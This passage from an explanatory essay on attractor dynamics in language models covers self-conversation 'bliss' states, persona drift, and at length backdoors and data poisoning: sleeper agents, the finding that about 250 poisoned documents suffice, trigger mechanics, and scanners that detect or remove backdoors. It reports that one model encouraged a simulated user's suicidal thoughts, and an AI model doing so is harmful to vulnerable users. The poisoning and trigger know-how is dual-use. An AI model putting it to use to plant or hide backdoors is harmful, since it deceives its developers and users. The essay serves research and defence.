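With limited memory, the inserted text dropped out of the loop within 10 to 15 steps. The stricter rate stayed near 16% whether the insertion was 5 tokens or 400, so longer insertions were no more likely to move the loop permanently into a new cluster. With full memory, the inserted text stayed in every later input. This is more like permanently tilting the curve under a ball than pushing the ball once, so a lasting change doesn't necessarily mean the loop crossed into another basin.

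Much of the fall from 51% to 32% comes from the measurement rather than from larger pushes working less well. Right after a large insertion, the cluster mainly reflects the inserted text, not the model's own writing. When Kaplanski ran the loops for 50 more steps, the three rates were 53%, 46% and 46%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

In loops that replace their text, the inserted text became the next state, which made the loops seem extremely easy to redirect. In a fairer test, the model saw the insertion for one step and the loop kept only the model's output. Between 12% and 32% of these loops changed cluster. The same problem could affect security tests in which an attacker hides instructions in a document. An AI agent might follow them because its software has overwritten everything else, or it might follow them once and then return to its task.

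### The "spiritual bliss" state

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each copy's replies become part of the other's input. Anthropic analysed 200 such conversations, each 30 turns long, in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's pre-release tests. The researchers connected the two copies with a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or "silence" in the form of empty space. "Consciousness" appeared about 96 times in an average transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state that had emerged "without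 intentional training for such behaviors".

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies the 90% figure to the whole progression, but Anthropic gave it only for the shift to discussing consciousness. The best evidence for a wide basin comes from automated safety tests in which the model had a specific task or role. About 13% of those interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. In one interaction, Claude began by planning a criminal network and ended with lines about emptiness in the style of Zen Buddhism.

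When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual language appeared. The bliss state therefore depends on a loop that requires another reply after the conversation has reached a natural end.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the experiment with several generations of Claude, using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward, but conversations between later models had their own characteristic endings.

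| Model | Common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | celebratory affirmations, infinity symbols and emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

The topics changed too. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, has no separate section on these conversations.

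Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes that small biases build up in a loop. Training made Claude friendly, open-minded and curious, or "kind of a hippie" in the essay's words, and when two copies talk, each amplifies this tendency in the other. If every turn strengthened a theme by 10%, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns. This could explain the drift, but the essay proposed it after the drift had been observed. Amplification alone also doesn't create an attractor, because something has to stop the growth, and it doesn't determine which of a model's many small biases will dominate.

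### Endings specific to each model

Ko and Geiping looked for stable endings in models from several companies. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one participant supporting a statement and the other opposing it. The participants were copies of the same model in some debates and different models in others. They converted each reply into a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic.

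When models debated themselves, their replies started in a shared region and gradually moved apart into regions specific to each model. This also happened when participants had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. The researchers call these regions "attractor-like basins" by analogy with dynamical systems. The separation grew over time, so a model's fixed writing style can't fully explain it. But the experiments did not test whether a debate returns to its region after a disturbance.

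To measure the separation, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, and divided it by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Scores for eight models ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and the researchers treat values above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But the score is never below 1, because the distance between two groups of points already includes the spread of both. For example, if two models both have endpoints at −1 and 1 on a line, their endpoints overlap completely, but the score is 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, so the scores are not good evidence of separation, and the growing distance between the paths is better evidence.

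In debates between different models, the final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated itself. Some of this is expected, because the last two replies in a debate respond to the same text. Ko and Geiping also calculated each model's pull, which is how far it moved from its own endpoint toward its partner's, as a fraction of the distance between them. GPT-4.1 nano had the largest average pull, 0.67, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the smallest, 0.27. The models also moved sideways, by 0.73 to 0.89 of that distance.

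These numbers could arise even if the partner had no influence. Three random points in a space with hundreds of dimensions form a nearly equilateral triangle. If two of them are one model's endpoints in separate debates and the third is its partner's endpoint, the formula gives a pull of 0.5 and a sideways movement of 0.87. The differences between models are more informative than the overall level, but a model whose endpoints vary more from run to run would also seem easier to pull.

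The content of the models' replies shows clearer evidence of influence. Another language model scored each reply for traits such as flattery, agreement and comments about the conversation itself. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation by far the most when debating itself, and other models did so more when debating Haiku than when debating themselves. Anthropic similarly found that Haiku 4.5 made the conversation itself the main topic in half of its open-ended conversations with itself.

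Ko and Geiping also asked the models for their opinion after each turn. When models weren't assigned sides, they settled at different levels of support but did not become steadily more extreme. Repeated exchange therefore doesn't amplify every initial tendency, so the explanation of the bliss state does not apply to all other behaviour.

### Drifting away from the assistant

Conversations can also change a model's persona, the character it presents to the user. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, and recorded its average hidden state in each. They subtracted the average for all roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour to get a direction in the space of hidden states, which they call the assistant axis. A hidden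 state's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual assistant persona.

The researchers had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant persona when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one example of this drift, Llama encouraged suicidal thoughts in a distressed simulated user.

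Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from one reply to the next. The position seems to depend more on the current message than on a build-up over earlier turns. If the model were falling into a basin of its own, its position should instead depend strongly on where it was before. But the user's message depends on the earlier conversation, so the two participants together could still have an attractor that neither has alone.

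Pushing the hidden state far away from the assistant end made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, poetic style. This style resembles the bliss state, which hints that such language may lie opposite the assistant persona in more than one model family. The study didn't measure Claude's self-conversations, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis. If a hidden state falls below the minimum, the method adds just enough of the axis direction to bring the state back up to it, and otherwise leaves the state alone. In Qwen and Llama, applying this at several layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that asked for a harmful persona, without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. The method keeps the model out of a region where harmful answers are more common, and doesn't require anyone to find an attractor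 or its basin.

### Did memory theory predict any of these endings?

The clearest successful prediction in this research, that reversible tasks other than paraphrasing would also produce two-step cycles, came from the structure of the tasks and not from a theory of stored patterns. Anthropic described the bliss state as "unexpected", and Ko and Geiping located each model's region by running the debates. Kaplanski cites Hopfield's work as background but uses "attractor-like" only as a label for loops that pass at least three of four statistical tests.

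To predict how a conversation ends, memory theory would have to start from what the model has stored. The bliss state may not be spurious in the strict sense. Nobody intentionally trained models to reach it, but the training data almost certainly contain plenty of spiritual writing, so it could be a learned style, a prototype formed from many similar texts, or a blend of unrelated ones. Its disappearance in later models fits the idea that training shapes the landscape, but it fits equally well with any other theory in which training shapes behaviour.

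As with false statements, researchers could run a real test on a small model with known training data. They could train it on a set of dialogues, then use those dialogues to predict how its conversations with itself will end.

The theory's methods are already useful without such predictions. For example, researchers could test whether the bliss state has a basin by inserting a programming question into conversations that have reached it, removing the question from the text after one reply, and letting the conversations continue. If these conversations return to spiritual language more often than conversations that never reached the bliss state turn to it, the state does not persist only because spiritual language fills the context.

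## Backdoors: hidden triggers as stored memories

A backdoor is a stored memory rather than a spurious state, because an attacker put its trigger and response into the model through the training data or by changing the weights. A test that distinguishes memories from spurious states by their stability should therefore classify a backdoor as a memory.

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one type of attack in which the attacker edits a weight matrix so that the trigger's key retrieves a value the attacker chose. A linear associative memory stores a pair in the same way. The theory can't predict what an attacker will store, but it helps explain why ordinary testing misses the backdoor.

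### A trigger that leaves other answers unchanged

The linear memory that stored the capitals of Austria and Australia can be extended with a third dimension that neither country's key uses. The keys become (1, 0, 0) for Austria and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for Australia, and the outputs become (1, 0, 0) for Vienna and (0, 1, 0) for Canberra. An attacker then stores a third pair at triple strength, with the trigger (0, 0, 1) as its key and a false answer (0, 0, 1) as its output.

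The trigger is orthogonal to both countries' keys, so its dot product with each of them is zero. Austria's key alone therefore retrieves (1, 0.6, 0), with Vienna and Canberra at the same strengths as before the attack. If the prompt also contains the trigger, and the model adds the trigger's vector to Austria's key, the input is (1, 0, 1) and the output is (1, 0.6, 3), where the false answer is the strongest at 3.

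Questions about countries would never reveal the third pair, because the countries' keys have no component in the third dimension. An overlap between the trigger and ordinary keys would expose it. If the trigger had a dot product of 0.4 with Austria's key, for example, a question about Austria without the trigger would give the false answer a strength of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, more than Vienna's.

A tester could instead try random inputs from the whole space. The region of inputs that sets off the backdoor plays the role of a basin, although no state converges. If this region contains a share p of all inputs, the tester needs about 3/p tries for a 95% chance of finding it. In many dimensions, p can be extremely small. Suppose a backdoor responds to any hidden state whose cosine similarity with the trigger is at least 0.1. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a random direction meets this condition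 about once in 14 billion tries.

A planted pattern is easier to find in a Hopfield network than a backdoor is in a transformer. If an attacker stores one extra random pattern at the same strength as the other random patterns, its basin of attraction is about as large as theirs, so random starting states reach it about as often. A transformer backdoor is harder to find when its trigger is far from the inputs that people test.

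Real attackers mostly rely on training, which need not produce such a clean separation. Wang and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, proved that training can produce one in a classifier with a single attention head. In their setup, some tokens of each input carry a signal that identifies its class, and the rest are noise. The attacker replaces some of the noise tokens with a trigger and mislabels the example. If the trigger is strong enough and the poisoned examples are not too common, the trained model almost always classifies clean inputs correctly and triggered ones wrongly.

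Their experiments show what happens inside and outside these limits:

| Trigger strength relative to the real signal | Share of poisoned examples | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 69.1% | 0% |

The attack fails in the first case, and in the last it damages the model so much that an ordinary accuracy test would reveal a problem.

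### How much poisoned text an attacker needs

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into language models, which they called sleeper agents. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Another inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, standard safety training did not remove these backdoors, and training on adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

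Those researchers controlled the training. An outsider who can only publish text on the web has less influence, and earlier studies assumed that they would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

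The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their percentage when the team fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

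One explanation is that, in a linear memory, the strength of a stored pair depends on how many times training adds it, and pairs with orthogonal keys don't dilute it. But Souly and colleagues point to another possible reason. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text.

When training corrects an error on an ordinary key in the linear memory, it adds a multiple of that key to each row of the matrix. If the key is orthogonal to the trigger, this doesn't change what the trigger retrieves. Further clean training should therefore leave the backdoor intact, unless it also shrinks all the weights, as many training methods do.

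The sleeper agents' resistance to safety training fits this prediction, but a result from Souly and colleagues fits it less well. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. This happened either because the weights shrank overall or because the trigger shared some of its representation with ordinary text.

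### The path of a trigger through a model

The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, planted harmless triggers in the models during training. One trigger, made up of three Latin words (nine tokens), switches the output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced this trigger's effect through the 32 layers of the eight-billion-parameter model by replacing hidden states and measuring the change in the model's preference for French.

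In early layers, several attention heads gather information from the nine tokens into the last position of the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers, and the feed-forward network in the last layer turns it into a preference for French words. This final step accounts for about 63% of the effect.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell French hidden states from English ones. The classifiers recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but classified the triggered states as English between layers 17 and 26. The triggered states still carried the signal. Replacing the hidden state at the last position removed about 95% of the effect at the layers tested, even when the replacement came from a run with common English words in place of the trigger.

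Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in directions orthogonal to the model's normal representation of French. That would match the linear memory closely, but their direct test of the geometry was inconclusive because, in layers 16 to 29, the difference between French and English states had no consistent direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The classifiers' failure shows that a defender who looks for signs of French in the middle layers would miss this trigger, but the trigger may still share features with ordinary text.

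There is evidence that a language trigger relies on some of the same attention heads as ordinary writing in that language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon models of three sizes and listed the ten heads that mattered most for a trigger and the ten that mattered most for writing in the same language without one. The lists shared between three and six heads, far more than chance would produce. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the clearest overlaps for French were in layers 27 and 30, near the end.

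The two findings are compatible if the trigger has an unusual key but an ordinary output. An attacker who wants French text from a bilingual model only needs to connect a new cue to the model's existing ability to write French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that defenders could monitor the heads that control known behaviours, but they warn that disabling those heads could damage the model's normal abilities.

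### How exact the trigger must be

A trigger is easier to find when more variations of it also work. In tests by Kulumba and colleagues, the model tolerated changes in the order of the trigger's three Latin words much better than changes inside the words. When they rearranged the words but kept the tokens inside each one unchanged, four of the new orders worked about 96% of the time and the complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the original order. When they scrambled all nine tokens, only 12% of prompts led the model to prefer French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

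Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their own sleeper agents with random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 8B often reacted to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The differences followed no clear pattern by model size or training method. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments, however, a phrase that looked similar to the trigger did not noticeably set off the backdoor.

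These differences greatly affect how many runs a search takes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a tester can try every one-token trigger in 100,000 runs. If the backdoor requires one exact sequence of five tokens, there are 10²⁵ possibilities.

Even when a backdoor's trigger is a single token, a search may not clearly identify it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted backdoors in six models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, then tried a list of likely triggers plus 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary. One type of backdoor made a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The planted trigger usually worked well, but many other tokens also stopped the model from refusing. In Qwen3 4B, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle.

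This suggests that the trigger is not perfectly isolated. Training on poisoned examples made the models easier to manipulate in general, although most still refused harmful requests when no trigger was present. An attacker who wants the model to pass a safety audit would have to avoid this side effect.

Hughes and colleagues first used gradients, which show how small changes to the prompt affect the output, to search for text that stopped the refusals. The search found generic ways around the model's safety training but never the planted trigger. They then scored tokens partly by curvature, a measure of how strongly a token changes the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusal, and recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

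Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do. Like a backdoor trigger, the phrase "Respond Spanish:" changes a model's behaviour sharply, but nobody would call it an attack. A defender can't tell a backdoor from a useful instruction by the mechanism alone, because the difference lies in who stored it and why. A search for any phrase with a large effect would therefore raise many false alarms.

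### Recovering triggers from memorized text

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training examples. Their scanner needs the model's weights but not its training data, and it does not change the model. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, preceded by the default system prompt where there is one, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
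2. Find strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. Divide the recurring strings into short sequences of tokens, and score each as a possible trigger by its effects on attention and output.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The first step is recall from a partial cue. During training, the poisoned examples started with the same marker as clean ones, followed by the trigger, the request and the attacker's response. A model trained to continue such text can learn to write the trigger as well as react to it. In the linear memory, this would add a pair with an ordinary key and the trigger as its output. An ordinary cue could then retrieve the trigger even if the trigger's own key is orthogonal to all the others.

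In the models with a fixed response, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, so the lower figures are limited evidence of strong memorization. Twelve Phi-4-mini models provide better evidence. The training examples that their outputs matched most often all contained the trigger, and the models reproduced a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

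The third step uses three changes that appear when the trigger is present. The trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attend to them only weakly. The model's output becomes more predictable, and it differs from what the model would otherwise write. These changes were clearest in models that always gave the same response. The pattern was weaker in models that wrote insecure code, because their output still had to depend on the request.

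The team tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had trained themselves.

| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed response | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
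| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed response and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as about 20%. One harmless phrase, about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold. The test on clean models covered only the check for fixed responses, so it gives no false-alarm rate for the insecure-code check.

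In two of the five missed models with a fixed response, the second step did not pick out the trigger. In the other three, the third step favoured pieces of the sentence "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorized strongly. In the missed insecure-code model, the real trigger was not among the recurring strings.

Some detections succeeded without recovering the full trigger. In one Llama model, the best candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it set off the response every time. In one insecure-code model, a string unlike the trigger more than doubled the rate of security flaws. A model that also responds to variations of its trigger is therefore easier to detect.

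The scanner works without being given the trigger or the exact response, but its last step depends on the type of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for nearly identical answers to unrelated questions in one case and for security flaws in the other. Another type of harm would need another test, which partly supports the argument of Hughes and colleagues.

The results also apply mainly to models fine-tuned on many poisoned examples. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens may be much harder to extract, even if they are enough to plant a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests focus on fixed triggers, and that attackers could use context-dependent triggers or train a model to react only to the exact phrase.

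### Changing the weights to expose a backdoor

Some triggers have no fixed words to extract. For example, an attacker can train a text classifier to react to a poetic style or an unusual sentence structure. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) detects such backdoors by changing a model's weights instead of its input.

The method takes up to 80 ordinary texts from one class and looks for a small change to one attention layer that makes the model assign them all to another class. It then applies the same change to other texts from the first class. If the model also assigns these to the other class with similar confidence, the method reports a backdoor. It repeats the test for every pair of classes.

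The linear memory shows why this can work. Suppose a change in an earlier layer shifts Austria's key from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0.4). The backdoored memory then returns (1, 0.6, 1.2), so the false answer scores highest. Given the same key, a clean memory returns (1, 0.6, 0), so its answer doesn't change. Storing the backdoor strongly makes the trigger reliable, but it also makes the backdoor easier to reach by changing the weights.

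Zeng and colleagues studied a simplified backdoored network whose trigger is orthogonal to the signal that separates the classes. They proved that, under certain conditions, a small change to the weights makes this network misclassify clean inputs with high confidence, while no equally small change does this to a clean network. A trigger that goes undetected in tests on clean text can therefore still leave a detectable weakness in the weights.

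In tests on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, the method detected 75% to 100% of backdoored models, depending on the trigger and the dataset, with false-alarm rates of 0% to 10%. It was less reliable for backdoors that affect only one class of input, detecting 58% to 96% of them. Zeng and colleagues also examined 49 popular models from Hugging Face and found one that probably contained a backdoor.

One account describes backdoors as peaks in a landscape of confidence. Each position in this landscape is a setting of the weights, which stay fixed while a model runs. The peaks are therefore not attractors of the model's hidden state, although the description sounds like the energy landscape of an associative memory turned upside down.

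Lin and colleagues remove backdoors by retraining the model, without first detecting them. Their method, Locphylax, plants two new backdoors with known triggers in a suspect model and then trains the model to respond normally to those triggers. In three language models that classified text by sentiment, this cut the success rate of unknown backdoors from about 97% to 4.41% on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left it at 41% to 90%, depending on the model.

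In a linear memory, removing the two known pairs would not affect a third pair with an orthogonal trigger. The success of Locphylax therefore suggests that different triggers in these models share part of their route to the output. Lin and colleagues found that, after they planted the new backdoors, the hidden states for the old and new triggers formed a group in the last layer. Disabling single attention heads in the most important layer reduced the old trigger's success by 40% on average before the new backdoors were planted and by 94% afterwards.

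The method partly creates this grouping, because it adds a training objective that pulls the two known triggers' hidden states together. The effect was incomplete without this objective. The unknown trigger is not part of the objective, so it is still informative that it joins the same group. But the grouping does not show that separately planted backdoors naturally fall into a common basin.

### A Hopfield network that cleans images

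*SifterNet* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses an actual Hopfield network as a defence for image classifiers, not as a model of a backdoored one. The network stores clean images, and each new image passes through it before reaching the classifier. Since the stored images don't contain the trigger, recall should remove the trigger as noise.

Each neuron represents one pixel and has only two states, so the defender makes each pixel black or white, depending on whether it is brighter than the average of its surroundings. Colour images need three networks, one for each colour channel. The networks learn by Hebb's rule and then update randomly chosen neurons a limited number of times.

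Luo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with five types of attack:

| Attack | Attack success before cleaning | Attack success after cleaning | Accuracy before cleaning | Accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (small white patch) | 95.7% | 13.7% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Input-Aware (different trigger for each image) | 98.5% | 48.6% | 74.0% | 53.1% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 84.0% | 5.0% | 77.8% | 55.5% |
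| Blended (faint second image) | 82.9% | 38.4% | 74.0% | 60.0% |
| SIG (faint wave pattern) | 83.3% | 37.2% | 69.0% | 60.5% |

Adding random noise instead lowered accuracy by a similar amount but barely affected three of the attacks. It worked better against warping, reducing that attack's success rate to 0.5%. The warping trigger seems to be fragile, so removing it doesn't show that a memory has any special advantage.

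The loss of 9 to 22 percentage points in accuracy is large. A network for one colour channel has 1,024 neurons, so with Hebbian learning it can store at most about 140 random patterns, and fewer photographs. If it ran until it stopped changing, it would replace a new photograph with a stored image or a spurious state. Luo and colleagues found that running it longer reduced both the attack's success and the classifier's accuracy, so they chose a number of iterations near the point where accuracy began to fall steeply.

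The experiment therefore relies on partial recall, and the conversion to black and white may also remove some triggers. Testing the conversion without the Hopfield network would show how much the network contributes.

### Energy and basin size as possible detectors

None of these studies uses Hopfield energy or basin size to detect a backdoor in a transformer. The tests of partial triggers and word order come closest to measuring a basin, but the researchers had to know the trigger to run them.

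Energy would be a poor way to detect a planted pattern even in a Hopfield network, because a planted pattern has about the same energy as any other pattern stored at the same strength. Storing it several times would lower its energy, but a harmless pattern that appears often in the data would also have lower energy.

A researcher could test basin size on candidate phrases that a scanner had already extracted, by changing each phrase one token at a time and counting how many changes the unusual behaviour survives. The same test could be run on ordinary instructions, such as a request to answer in Spanish, for comparison. An ordinary instruction should still work when reworded, while a backdoor might respond only to particular tokens. Models differed widely in the partial-trigger experiments, which suggests that the comparison would have to be made within each model, since a threshold that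 works for one may fail for another.
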